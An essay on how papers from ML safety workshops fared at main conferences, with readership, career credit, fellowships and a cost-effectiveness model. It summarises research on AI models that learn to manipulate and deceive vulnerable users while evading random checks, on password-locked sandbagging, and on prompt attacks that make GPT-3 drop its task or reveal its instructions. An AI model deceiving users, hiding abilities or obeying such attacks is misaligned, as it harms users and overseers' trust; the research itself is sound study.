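| 18 November | AAAI decisions | Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning |
| 9 December | The workshop meets | All twenty |
| 20 January 2023 | ICLR decisions | The three ICLR papers |
| Early 2023 | UAI and ICIP deadlines | The Reward Hypothesis is False; Training Time Adversarial Attack |
| 17 May 2023 | NeurIPS 2023 deadline | Probabilistically Robust PAC Learning |
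| 1 February 2024 | ICML 2024 deadline | Tracking the Risk of Machine Learning Systems |

When the workshop closed submissions, four of the nine papers were already under review at ICLR or AAAI, which later published them. Their authors had written the full versions first and would have submitted them to those conferences even without the workshop.

A group that had just met the ICLR deadline could enter the workshop with very little extra work, since its paper was finished and needed at most some cutting. The workshop also offered $100,000 in prizes, half of it for papers that discussed catastrophic or existential risk. A robustness researcher with no particular interest in safety could add a page on such risks and compete for that half.

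Acceptance by the workshop could do little to help these papers at ICLR. Reviewers there are not supposed to know who wrote a submission, so authors could hardly mention that the workshop had accepted it. Authors made their last revisions before ICLR's decision three weeks before the workshop's poster session on 9 December, so they could use visitors' suggestions only in the final version, after acceptance. Only the workshop's own reviews might have helped earlier. If they arrived in October, an author might have learned of an objection before ICLR's reviewers raised it in November.

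The CVPR paper is a borderline case. Its authors submitted it to CVPR six weeks after the workshop deadline but four weeks before the workshop met. It studies models such as CLIP, which match images to written labels. CLIP often has the right label among its top five guesses but not in first place, so the authors detect uncertain images and use a dictionary of concepts to make the labels more precise. The main result was complete before the workshop met, since the workshop and CVPR abstracts both report that the method raised CLIP's accuracy by 17.13 per cent on uncertain images and by 3.6 per cent on the whole test set.

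For the remaining four papers, the authors submitted the archival version after the workshop. Their workshop versions were much closer to preliminary versions in the usual sense, and two of the papers changed in substance.

*Probabilistically Robust PAC Learning*, by Vinod Raman, Unique Subedi and Ambuj Tewari, studied when a system can learn to resist most, rather than all, small alterations of its inputs. Resisting every alteration is sometimes impossible for a "proper" learner, one that must choose its answer from a fixed set of rules. Earlier researchers had found examples in which the weaker demand made learning possible. The workshop paper reported that for some sets of rules, a proper learner cannot meet even the weaker demand. The NeurIPS paper kept this result and added a family of other weakened demands under which proper learning does work. Its new title reflects this broader study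 of robustness between the average case and the worst case.

Maxime Heuillet and Audrey Durand's paper took longer. At the workshop they proposed RandCBP, an algorithm for deciding when to pay for information about whether a deployed system is making mistakes. They called their experimental results preliminary. The ICML version, with Ola Ahmad as a third author, covers a wider class of problems and adds a second algorithm that can use background information about each case. The workshop paper's title was about monitoring a deployed classifier's error rate, which the ICML version includes as a worked application. The ICML deadline was sixteen months after the workshop's, so a count at the end of 2023 would have missed this paper.

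Even here, a later date does not prove that the workshop helped. Authors may have sent their ICML or UAI paper somewhere else first. For example, if ICLR had rejected *The Reward Hypothesis is False* in January 2023, its authors could have sent it to UAI a few weeks later, and an outsider who saw only the two published versions would think that a workshop paper had developed into a conference paper.

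Some of the eleven remaining papers were probably under review at ICLR too. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) gives ICLR's total for 2023 as 4,966 submissions, and the conference accepted roughly 32 per cent. If workshop papers were accepted at the same rate, three acceptances would imply about nine submissions, six of them unsuccessful. The real number may be lower, because workshop papers have passed one review and are probably a little better than average. If ICLR rejected a paper, its workshop version began as an additional showing and became the final version only because of that rejection.

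### The same test for SoLaR

The deadlines came in a different order in 2024. SoLaR stopped taking submissions on 14 September and announced its decisions on 9 October. ICLR 2025 took full papers until 1 October, so an author aiming for both had to submit to SoLaR first.

Although this makes the workshop paper look preliminary, the author had to submit to ICLR eight days before hearing from SoLaR, so the workshop's decision and reviews could not improve the ICLR submission. SoLaR also accepted submissions to NeurIPS 2024, which announced its decisions on 25 September. An author could therefore learn that NeurIPS had rejected a paper, submit it to ICLR the following week, and hear from SoLaR the week after that.

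Three of the 71 papers in NeurIPS's programme for SoLaR 2024 took different routes.

Francis Ward's *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* appeared at AAAI 2025 under the same title. AAAI's deadline was 15 August, a month before SoLaR's, and its decisions came out on 9 December, five days before the workshop met, so Ward was presenting a paper that AAAI had already accepted. The paper proposes conditions for counting an AI system as a person, including agency and self-awareness, and finds the evidence about current language models inconclusive. It shows that a conceptual safety paper can enter a main track without a theorem or a new experiment, though AAAI opened its special track on alignment that year.

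*Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge in LLMs Trained on User Feedback*, by Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues, was accepted at ICLR 2025. The researchers trained language models to please simulated users and found that the models learned to manipulate them. When only 2 per cent of users were easy to manipulate, a model could learn to identify those users and behave well with the rest, so an evaluator who sampled conversations at random would probably miss the problem. The ICLR version was titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, and the authors would have submitted it while SoLaR's reviewers were still reading the workshop version.

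Only *The Elicitation Game*, by Felix Hofstätter and colleagues, was accepted at a venue whose deadline fell after the workshop. It appeared at ICML 2025, whose deadline was at the end of January. Hofstätter and colleagues imitated sandbagging on a safety test by training language models to hide an ability unless a prompt contained a password. They then compared ways of bringing the ability out. The subtitle changed from *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation Techniques* to *Evaluating Capability Elicitation Techniques*. They had almost seven weeks to act on comments made at the December workshop, so those comments could have shaped the ICML submission.

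These three papers were chosen because their later venues are known, so they can't be used to estimate how many of the 71 reached a main track. They do show that a single poster session can include a paper already accepted elsewhere, one awaiting a decision and one not yet submitted.

### How four papers changed

Comparing a paper's versions is the clearest way to find out how reviewing changed it. A change can be credited to a reviewer with some confidence if the reviewer asked for it, the authors agreed in their reply, and the next version contains it. If a change only came after the review, the authors might have made it anyway.

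*ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) notes that NeurIPS still releases the reviews of rejected papers only if the authors agree. At NeurIPS, unlike at ICLR, reviewers' demands are therefore easier to study for accepted papers than for rejected ones.

The four papers below were all posters at the 2022 ML Safety workshop.

| Workshop title | Archival version | Deadline before or after the workshop's |
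|---|---|---|
| Interpretability in the Wild | ICLR 2023, same title | Two days before |
| Semantic Uncertainty | ICLR 2023, same title | Two days before |
| Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs | ICML 2023, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* | Almost four months after |
| Towards Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games | NeurIPS 2023, *Honesty Is the Best Policy: Defining and Mitigating AI Deception* | Seven and a half months after |

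#### Interpretability in the Wild

Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The model has 144 attention heads, components that move information from one word to another. The researchers identified 26 that are mainly responsible for the answer. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others suppress the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining one. The researchers then tested whether these heads could do the task without the rest of the model, whether any important heads were missing from the set, and whether each one was needed.

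The paper was among the first detailed explanations of how a language model performs a natural task, and it became a standard reference in mechanistic interpretability. But the workshop did not prepare it for ICLR. The full paper was due at ICLR two days before the workshop deadline, so the two committees reviewed the same work at nearly the same time. Any changes that ICLR's reviewers prompted would have come in November, before the workshop's poster session.

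#### Semantic Uncertainty

Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar studied when a language model's answers are uncertain. Farquhar, who also listed the reasons why alignment researchers avoid peer-reviewed venues, used such a venue for this work.

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many answers. The trouble is that different sentences can mean the same thing. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Treated as three separate answers, these have an entropy of 0.94, which suggests serious doubt. Kuhn and colleagues instead group answers that imply each other, add up the probabilities in each group, and calculate

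*semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log p(c)*

where *p(c)* is the total probability of meaning *c*. The two Paris answers now count as one with a probability of 0.9, and the entropy falls to 0.33. The model is fairly sure of its answer and was only undecided about how to phrase it.

ICLR accepted the paper under the same title, and as with *Interpretability in the Wild*, the authors had to submit it to ICLR before the workshop. The bigger changes came after ICLR. In 2024 Farquhar, Jannik Kossen, Kuhn and Gal published *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* in the journal *Nature*. They tested newer models, extended the method to longer texts such as biographies, and added a version for models that do not reveal their probabilities.

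They also narrowed the claim to detecting "confabulations", wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. The method doesn't detect errors that a model repeats because it learned them in training. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy averaged a score of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy. The score is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would give 0.5. None of this later work could have influenced the ICLR decision, and it would be odd to attribute that work to a workshop eighteen months earlier.

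#### Adversarial policies in Go

The Go paper by Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues changed the most. Its first opponent won by making KataGo pass and end the game too early, which worked because of the scoring rules. Human players would agree at the end of a game that certain stones are dead and remove them, but the rules commonly used for computer Go count those stones as alive unless a player has captured them. Go players soon objected that the opponent had exploited a technicality rather than outplayed KataGo.

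The researchers then added a simple defence that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the first attack no longer worked. They trained a new opponent against the defended version, and this one wins by capturing stones. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around one of the opponent's groups, and surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring.

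With an improved method, the win rate rose from over half against a nearly superhuman KataGo in the workshop paper to over 97 per cent against KataGo at superhuman settings in the ICML paper, which is why "professional-level" became "superhuman" in the title. The attack also worked on other strong Go programs, and people could learn it. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong amateur player, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play.

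ICML's reviewers did not cause these changes, since newspapers reported Pelrine's victories in February 2023, before ICML released its reviews in March. The public objections are a more likely cause, because the new attack addresses them so directly, but the researchers could also see the first attack's weakness for themselves. The workshop may have added to the pressure. Whatever the cause, an early result with an obvious weakness became one that was much harder to dismiss, which is the sort of improvement people hope will follow a preliminary version.

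#### Defining deception

Ward's paper on deception began as a purely conceptual one, and he was the only author listed at the workshop. He defined deception using structural causal games, which are diagrams of what each player knows, decides and wants, together with the rules that link these. The definition applies to a learning system without assuming that it has a human mind. Ward tested the definition against examples where most people have clear intuitions.

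By the end of 2023, Francesca Toni, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt had joined Ward as co-authors, and NeurIPS had accepted the paper for its main track under a new title, *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. The abstract keeps its opening sentence about deceptive agents and its claim that no overarching theory of deception for learning agents exists. In the NeurIPS version, a system deceives someone if it intentionally causes them to believe something false that it does not itself believe. This excludes honest mistakes, in which the system shares the false belief, and side effects that play no part in the system's plan.

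The paper made its definition of deception usable for engineers by adding graphical criteria and experiments with reinforcement learning agents and language models. The criteria, which the paper proved, let a designer rule out deception in some cases by inspecting the diagram of a game, without knowing exactly how the system will behave. In the language model experiments, the system's goal was for an evaluator to judge it truthful, which is not the same as being truthful if the evaluator makes mistakes. The paper reported that its results could be used to reduce deception in both kinds of system.

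At NeurIPS, the authors most likely added the experiments before submitting in May, not because main-track reviewers demanded them. Authors there cannot revise a paper while it is under review, and a committee would rarely accept one because its authors promised to add the central experiments later. They may have anticipated what reviewers would want, received comments from the workshop, or had more time and more colleagues.

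Whatever its cause, the change matters for conceptual work because the philosophical argument stayed almost intact but reached the main track with a proof and an experiment. A year later, Ward's paper on personhood reached a main track without either.

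## Does a paper that stays at a workshop lose readers, or its authors credit?

When conference proceedings were printed books, a paper outside them was hard to obtain. Researchers now read most papers online, so they can find a workshop paper about as easily as a main-track one. A workshop paper can still earn its authors less credit, because universities and employers cannot read every applicant's papers and often judge them by where they appeared.

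### How readers find a non-archival paper

*Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022), a study of attacks on language models, appeared on arXiv on 17 November 2022, three weeks before the ML Safety workshop met. Its arXiv page has a comment naming the workshop, a permanent identifier, and links to Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar, two search engines for research. These engines match the references in other papers to the works they cite and count each citation, whether or not the cited work appeared in any proceedings.

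Readers can also find many workshop papers on OpenReview. The NeurIPS website still had a page for *Ignore Previous Prompt* in August 2026. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, also has one, with a citation that other authors can copy.

*The Best Rejected Papers* (Neumann, 2025) linked conference submissions on OpenReview to their records on Semantic Scholar. Searching for the exact title worked for about 80 per cent of them. Most of the failures were papers whose titles contained mathematical notation or had changed. A paper that stays at a workshop keeps its title, but one that moves to a main track under a new title may have its citations split between two records.

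The bibliography dblp is less favourable to workshop papers. As of August 2024, Fábio Perez's dblp page listed the paper only as an arXiv preprint, with no mention of the workshop. Because dblp numbers preprints separately from conference papers, readers can still find the paper there, but a count of Perez's conference papers will leave it out.

Many researchers read a paper's arXiv version even when a conference version exists. In *What is the relationship between conference and workshop papers?*, Jagielski writes that he prefers the arXiv version because authors usually keep it up to date, can format it as they like, and don't put it behind a paywall. But he considers the conference version the safest to cite, since some people strongly object to citing arXiv. A paper that is only on arXiv therefore loses few readers like him, but might lose a few citations from authors who object.

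Jagielski also mentions "flag planting", which means posting a thin paper quickly to claim an idea. Readers who have come across such papers have some reason to distrust a preprint that has passed only a workshop's review. They may have to check more of it themselves than they would with a main-track paper.

### Three papers that stayed at the workshop

Three posters from the 2022 ML Safety workshop found readers without a later archival version.

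| | Ignore Previous Prompt | Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter | Two-Turn Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Attacks on language models | Weaknesses of an image generator's filter | Whether debate helps people answer hard questions |
| First on arXiv | 17 November 2022 | 3 October 2022 | October 2022 |
| Workshop award | Best paper, in adversarial robustness | Best paper | None known |
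| Later archival version | None known | None known | None known |

The evidence that none of these papers moved beyond its workshop is good but not conclusive, because publication lists can omit a version with a new title. In July 2026, ML Anthology's page *Perez, Fabio* listed four publications, with *Ignore Previous Prompt* only under NeurIPS workshops. The Stable Diffusion paper's first author, Rando, records its workshop award on his website, and in July 2024 dblp listed only the preprint. In November 2025, the debate paper appeared only as a preprint on *Alicia Parrish*, a list of its first author's publications.

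#### Ignore Previous Prompt

Perez and Ribeiro studied GPT-3, which they described as the most widely deployed language model in production at the time. They found that people with little skill could make it abandon its assigned task or reveal its developer's instructions. This matters to any company that builds a product on a language model, because its customers can type whatever they like.

The website Awesome LLM Papers listed Perez and Ribeiro's paper with 55 citations in October 2025. That figure is best treated as a minimum, because such sites often leave citation counts unchanged for years. A student also summarised the paper in *Prompt-based Attack on LLMs*, written for a university course on trustworthy machine learning.

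The timing helped. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than two weeks after the preprint appeared and nine days before the workshop. Millions of people could soon experiment with a language model, and companies began to build products on such models. If a main-track paper on the same subject had been submitted in November to a conference that took four months to decide, it would have come out well into 2023.

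#### Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter

*Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) showed that the filter overlooked violence. The filter's developers had documented it poorly, so users could not tell what it missed or help to improve it. Rando and colleagues therefore argued that developers who release models should make their safety measures fully open and document them properly, so that outsiders could find and repair weaknesses, as they do in computer security.

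Rando and colleagues' paper had readers before the workshop took place. Boykis (2022), a machine learning engineer, came across the preprint while writing a blog post about Stable Diffusion and its filter, and published the post three weeks before the poster session. Rando and colleagues posted five versions of the paper between 3 October and 10 November and have not revised it since. The version people now read is about a month older than the poster session, so comments from visitors there could not have improved it.

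#### Two-Turn Debate

In the third paper, *Two-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) concluded that debate was not a helpful format for such questions. Negative results like this one are useful only if other researchers know about them, since otherwise they see only the successful experiments.

This paper did become known. When a later study reported that debate helped people judge answers, a forum commenter doubted the result. Another replied that some of the study's co-authors had already published two papers in which debate had not helped. Those papers made it less plausible that the group reported only what it hoped to find. One of them had appeared at a non-archival workshop, but this did not weaken the argument.

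Much the same group had presented *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) in Dublin that May, at a workshop on learning from natural language. The Association for Computational Linguistics publishes proceedings for its workshops, so this paper has editors, page numbers and a publisher. Both workshop papers report that a form of debate failed, but only the Dublin paper is archival. A university that requires "published" papers could count it and exclude the other.

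### Why the famous papers mislead

These three papers show that a workshop paper can find readers, but not that it usually does. They are among the best known from the workshop, and two of them won awards. The organisers gave ten best paper awards, according to Hodgeson (2023) in *Large Language Model Misbehavior is Dangerous*, an essay published by AE Studio, Perez and Ribeiro's employer. With 133 posters on the programme, three papers chosen at random would include two or more winners only about 1.5 per cent of the time.

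Citations make such selection worse because a few papers receive a large share of them. If nine workshop papers have ten citations each and one has 1,000, the mean is 109 but the median is ten, and the median is a much better guide to what an author can expect. No published count covers the workshop's 133 posters, so their median is unknown. Most of the posters probably have far fewer citations than the famous ones.

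The lesser-known papers were as easy to find as the famous ones, but fewer people had a reason to look for them. NeurIPS still displays all their abstracts on the workshop's page. In one of these papers, Oonishi, Nakai and Suzuki tested patches that hide objects from the detectors YOLOv2 and SSD, both several years old by 2022, while Perez and Ribeiro tested a language model that many companies were using. Other posters with no known archival version proposed ways to cope with changes in data or to adapt an image classifier to its surroundings. These problems are useful to work on, but many other papers address them.

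Even complete citation counts would not show how much a paper or its authors lose by staying at a workshop. Papers that moved to a main track would probably have more citations, but their authors had often continued to work on them because the early results were promising. These papers also had more experiments and, in several cases, more co-authors. To isolate the effect of the venue, a researcher would have to compare accepted and rejected main-track submissions of equal quality.

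The papers on which the committees disagreed in the two NeurIPS experiments could almost have provided such a comparison. NeurIPS accepted nearly all of them, which was fair to the authors but left no group of similar papers that had been rejected by chance.

### How far do acceptance and influence come apart?

Neumann's dataset, which links 38,262 submissions to ICLR and NeurIPS with their citation counts, shows that accepted papers generally have more citations than rejected ones. But some rejected papers have been very influential. ICLR rejected RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook, in 2020, and it has since received more than 20,000 citations. Its authors left it as a preprint.

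RoBERTa is an atypical preprint, though, because it came with a model that anybody could download, and many people cite the paper because they used the model. People don't have that reason to cite a philosophical argument about alignment.

Neumann became interested in the question after *Deep Contextualized Word Representations*, which he co-wrote, was rejected by ICLR and then won a best paper award elsewhere, almost unchanged. The case is an example of inconsistent reviewing, but it does not show that papers do well without a main track, because the paper was published at another venue.

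The dataset probably makes rejected papers look better cited than they are. Most of the submissions that Neumann could not match to a public paper had been rejected or withdrawn. Papers that nobody can find have no citations, so leaving them out raises the average. Authors can also keep a paper private if NeurIPS rejects it, and presumably do so less often when they are still proud of the work.

Neumann also found more well-cited rejected papers at ICLR in 2024 and 2025 than in earlier years, and took this as a sign that reviewing was getting worse. But ICLR's submissions roughly quadrupled between 2023 and 2026, so it would have rejected more good papers even if reviewers had been just as careful.

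Cortes and Lawrence looked up the citations of papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2014. Reviewers' quality scores correlated with later citations among the rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere, but not among the accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

A workshop paper's readership therefore probably depends on why the paper stayed at the workshop. If main-track reviewers scored it very low, it probably has weaknesses that would also put readers off. If it narrowly missed acceptance, or its authors never submitted it to a main track, its absence from the main track is little reason to expect fewer readers.

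### What counts on a CV

Research institutes differ in whether they count workshop papers in their conference totals. In April 2026 MCML (2026) announced 40 accepted papers at ICLR, 33 in the main track and seven in workshops. Mila (2026), an AI institute in Quebec, gave a total of 70 for the same conference, counting only main-track papers, and described its workshop papers as "dozens more".

CSRankings, a well-known ranking of computer science departments, uses dblp's data to count papers at selected conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, but it doesn't count workshop papers. A department that wants to rise in this ranking has a reason to prefer a candidate with three main-track papers to one with ten workshop papers, even if the workshop papers have more readers.

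Doctoral requirements vary too much for a general rule. A thesis does not always have to consist of published work, as Turner's shows. But some universities let students build a thesis from articles and require some of those articles to have appeared in journals or conference proceedings. A student there with a non-archival paper may still have to write another one.

Workshop papers can also help people start a doctorate. Rando won his award in December 2022 and announced in March 2023 that he had accepted a doctoral position at ETH Zurich. One of his two supervisors, Florian Tramèr, had co-written the Stable Diffusion paper with him and could judge him without relying on the venue or the prize. Rando had also co-written an earlier paper for the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, so it is unclear how much the workshop paper helped.

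Outside universities, people sometimes give a workshop paper the prestige of the conference that hosts it. Hodgeson opened his essay by saying that AE Studio had won an award at NeurIPS 2022, and explained a few paragraphs later that the award came from a workshop. AE Studio builds software and advises companies on data science, and the essay ends with an invitation to prospective clients. Few of them would know the difference between a workshop award and a main-track one, so the workshop award was probably worth nearly as much to the company.

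### How safety fellowships report their papers

Fellowship programmes that train safety researchers advertise their participants' publications, and these adverts show what they expect applicants to value. London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs pays participants to spend about three months writing a paper in a small team with an experienced supervisor. Its adverts reported these results:

| Cohort | Reported publications |
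|---|---|
| 2023 | Four of five groups had papers at NeurIPS workshops or at ICLR |
| 2024 | All five papers were at NeurIPS workshops |
| Spring 2025 | Half of the papers were at NeurIPS, one of them as a talk |

The 2023 figure comes from Robertson (2024), in *[AI safety research programme] LASR Labs*, a message to a mailing list for women in machine learning. The figure combines workshops and conferences, so an applicant could not tell how many of the four groups had reached a main track.

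LASR Labs advertised its workshop papers until it had main-conference papers to advertise instead. *LASR Labs applications open* recommended the programme to people who hoped to publish in academia, and cited its 2024 workshop papers as evidence. *LASR Labs Summer 2026 applications are open* made the same recommendation but cited papers at NeurIPS itself. *LASR Labs Winter 2027 applications are open* still allowed a preprint or a workshop paper as a team's final output, but highlighted three papers from the NeurIPS 2025 main conference.

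The same adverts suggest that employers in AI safety do not require main-track papers. LASR Labs reported that 90 per cent of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security, at places including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and OpenAI. Many of them took part in years when the programme's papers appeared mainly at workshops. But LASR Labs chose its participants carefully and introduced them to supervisors who could recommend them, so their papers may have had little to do with their being hired. The figure also comes from the programme's own advertising.

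MATS, a larger programme that pairs new researchers with mentors in alignment, governance and security, also presents workshop and main-track acceptances together. On its page for the summer 2024 cohort, MATS lists research on manipulation by language models as a notable output because NeurIPS workshops had accepted it. It lists this beside a contribution to a paper on debate that won a best paper award at ICML. MATS doesn't mention there that ICLR later accepted the manipulation paper for its main track. Its general list of research shows each paper's authors and date and has a field for citations, which draws more attention to a paper's influence than to its venue.

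Some programmes treat papers as only one kind of result. The organisers of AI Safety Camp, where volunteers work on projects in teams, reviewed their 2025 edition in *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* (2025). They counted papers, resources for other researchers, funded follow-up projects, and participants who had moved into full-time safety work. A participant who gets a job in the field through a camp project may have no reason to turn a workshop paper into a conference paper.

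### Researchers who publish on their own sites

Many safety researchers work for AI companies, non-profits or government institutes rather than universities. The lower standing of workshop papers arguably matters little to them, because their employer pays them to solve a problem rather than to collect publications, and can judge the work directly. The employer often has a website that other safety researchers already follow. Anthropic, for example, publishes much of its research on the inner workings of language models on a site of its own. Such a team can skip even the workshop, and main-track review may not be worth the several extra months it takes.

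This is a good reply about readership, but organisations with their own readers still go to conferences. The UK's AISI publishes its own reports on trends in advanced AI, yet it announced in *UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025* (2025) that it would present ten papers there. It also helped to host a workshop. Conferences give such an institute criticism from outsiders and a chance to meet potential hires.

The reply also assumes that people stay in their current jobs. A researcher at a non-profit may later apply for a university post and compete with candidates who spent the same years publishing in main tracks. The hiring committee may not know anybody in AI safety and is likely to compare publication lists. A widely read workshop paper can still help if the applicant has a referee who explains why it mattered.

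Venue matters most for authors whom readers and employers have no other way to judge. Many people will open a preprint because it comes from a well-known laboratory, and a supervisor's recommendation can make up for a short list of publications. Someone working alone, or at a university with no safety researchers, may have neither advantage. Because main-track review is anonymous, acceptance gives that person evidence of quality that doesn't depend on connections.

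## Did the workshops bring more researchers into safety?

A workshop can succeed even if none of its papers are later accepted to a main track, as long as it changes what researchers work on afterwards. A specialist in image recognition might hear a talk on Trojans and start a project on them, or a professor might offer a safety problem to next year's students. The organisers of the 2022 ML Safety workshop offered authors money to take a first step towards working on safety.

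### The 2022 prizes

Dan Hendrycks announced the workshop on the Effective Altruism Forum. Half of the $100,000 in prizes was for the best papers, and the other half was for researchers who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk from AI. The analysis had to engage with existing arguments for existential risk or with strategies to reduce it, so a general remark that AI might be dangerous would not have qualified.

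The announcement suggests some arguments an author could have made. For example, it notes that anomaly detection had been useful for catching proxy gaming, in which a system scores well on a measure without achieving what the measure is meant to track. The designer of an anomaly detector could have argued that an advanced system might game its objectives in ways people would miss, and that the detector would warn them. Authors could also use the X-Risk Sheet, an existing form that helps researchers analyse how their safety papers relate to existential risk.

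Prize-winners put their analyses of existential risk in an appendix, which may be why only one abstract in the workshop's programme mentions it by name, even though $50,000 in prizes was available for discussing it. An appendix was also easy to leave out of a conference version. Writing such an analysis shows that the author spent some time on the arguments, but not that their next project was any different.

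The winning risk analyses are much less well documented than the best papers, so it is hard to tell how strict the judges were. If the organisers divided the best-paper money equally among the ten winners that Hodgeson reported, each received $5,000. Two of the ten were the papers on attacking GPT-3 and on the Stable Diffusion filter. Oxford's Department of Computer Science reported a third winner in *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop*: *All's Well That Ends Well*, by Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse, Lewis Hammond and Alessandro Abate. It is about agents that cause damage while carrying out a task, such as a robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room. The researchers found that penalising an agent according to measures of its impact on its surroundings could prevent side effects while still letting it finish its task.

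That award did not bring Skalse and Abate into safety, since the NeurIPS programme lists two other alignment papers by them at the same workshop. Perez and Ribeiro, who wrote the GPT-3 paper and worked for a software company, are more plausible newcomers. They called their attack tool, PromptInject, an alignment framework and wrote that simple inputs could easily "misalign" GPT-3. But authors can adopt a workshop's vocabulary without changing what they study.

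### The Center for AI Safety's estimate

In July 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that Hendrycks directs and that gave out the prizes, published a cost-effectiveness model of several programmes, including the workshop. The model ignores publications altogether. It measures benefit in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of work, at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, by a research scientist who

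- has average ability for a machine learning researcher and is at peak productivity;
- works on a subject as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness;
- does the work now rather than in the future, and stays in AI.

Other work counts for more or less than this. CAIS considered Trojans ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, for instance, so a year of otherwise identical work on Trojans is worth ten QARYs. For each participant, the modellers calculated

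*QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × probability of staying in AI) dt*

over the 60 years from the start of the programme. Scientist-equivalence is the value of an hour of the participant's work compared with an hour of a research scientist's. The benefit of a programme is the difference between the total with it and the total without it.

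The modellers began with an imaginary programme that costs $100,000 and has 100 identical participants. Without it, the participants would all do research of no relevance to safety. With it, each spends 60 years on research 1 per cent as relevant as adversarial robustness, which is worth 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 QARYs. The programme therefore produces 100 × 0.6 = 60 QARYs, or 600 per $1 million.

They then replaced these assumptions one group at a time with estimates for the real workshop.

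| Stage | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cost and expected number of participants | 340 | 3,100 |
| Seniority of participants | 710 | 6,500 |
| Ability, and relevance of their research | 5,200 | 47,000 |
| Productivity, leaving AI, and discounting the future | 360 | 3,300 |

The budget was $110,000, nearly all of it for prizes. A total of 340 QARYs, at 0.6 each, implies about 570 participants, including people who submitted work and people who watched at least one complete presentation.

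The second stage doubled the estimate because the modellers valued a professor's work at ten times a scientist's, and a doctoral student's or engineer's at a tenth of a scientist's. They expected doctoral students' work after graduating to be worth 0.67 times a scientist's on average, since some would become scientists or professors.

In the third stage, the modellers kept everyone's ability at the average but assumed a much larger effect on the relevance of people's research, and the total rose sevenfold. It fell by a factor of 14 in the last stage, mainly because they valued research 20 per cent less for each year of delay. At that rate, 60 years of steady work are worth about as much as four and a half years of work done today.

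Dividing each stage by the one before gives a rough breakdown of the final estimate:

*570 participants × 2.1 for seniority × 0.073 for added relevance × 4.1 years ≈ 360 QARYs*

The 0.073 is an average over the 570 participants. A researcher who moves from an irrelevant subject to Trojans gains 10 units of relevance, so the average would be about the same if four participants made that move and nobody else changed anything. CAIS's estimate is therefore roughly equivalent to a claim that the workshop permanently redirected four researchers of typical seniority.

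The modellers compared the workshop with other programmes and with directly funding a researcher.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML Safety social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| The workshop with $75,000 less in prizes | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
| The workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
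| One talented scientist working on Trojans for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| One talented doctoral student working on Trojans for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The social event ranks highest in the table because it cost only about $15 per participant, compared with about $200 for the workshop, but the modellers thought that it would not scale as well. The last $75,000 of prize money bought 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per $1 million, compared with 7,000 per $1 million for the cheaper workshop. Even 1,500 is far more than funding a scientist achieves. However, the modellers had calibrated the link between prize money and participation "very informally", so the exact figure for the cheaper workshop means little.

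### How far to trust it

CAIS had an interest in the result. Its director had co-organised the workshop, and he gave the modellers high-level guidance early on and later checked some of their work. Some of the model's results were unflattering, since they implied that most of the prize money had relatively little effect. The modellers also published their code and called their analysis a starting point for discussion.

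The comparison with direct funding favours the workshop in one respect. The modellers assumed that a funded scientist stops working on Trojans when the money runs out, while a participant's slight change of direction can last for the rest of a career. If the workshop's effect also lasted only a year, it would produce fewer than 90 QARYs, or about 800 per $1 million, which is still several times the figure for the scientist.

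The evidence for an effect on research direction is much weaker. The modellers asked practitioners with direct experience of such programmes what participants had been working on and how the programme might have changed it. In the calculation for the Trojan Detection Challenge, based on such answers, half of the scientists, professors and students were supposedly working on Trojans before the challenge, with a relevance of 10, and half on subjects with a relevance of 0.1, for an average of 5.05. The modellers then assumed, though nobody had observed it, that the challenge shifted 2 per cent of all this research to Trojans, which raised the average to 5.15.

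The modellers thought it "plausible" that writing a risk analysis, along with the ordinary influence of a workshop, had slightly changed what authors did later. They did not claim that authors had done more relevant work than usual in order to take part. The workshop's estimated benefit is proportional to the assumed change in later work. If the true effect were a twentieth as large, the workshop would produce about 165 QARYs per $1 million, no better than funding the scientist, and it would take five such workshops to redirect one researcher.

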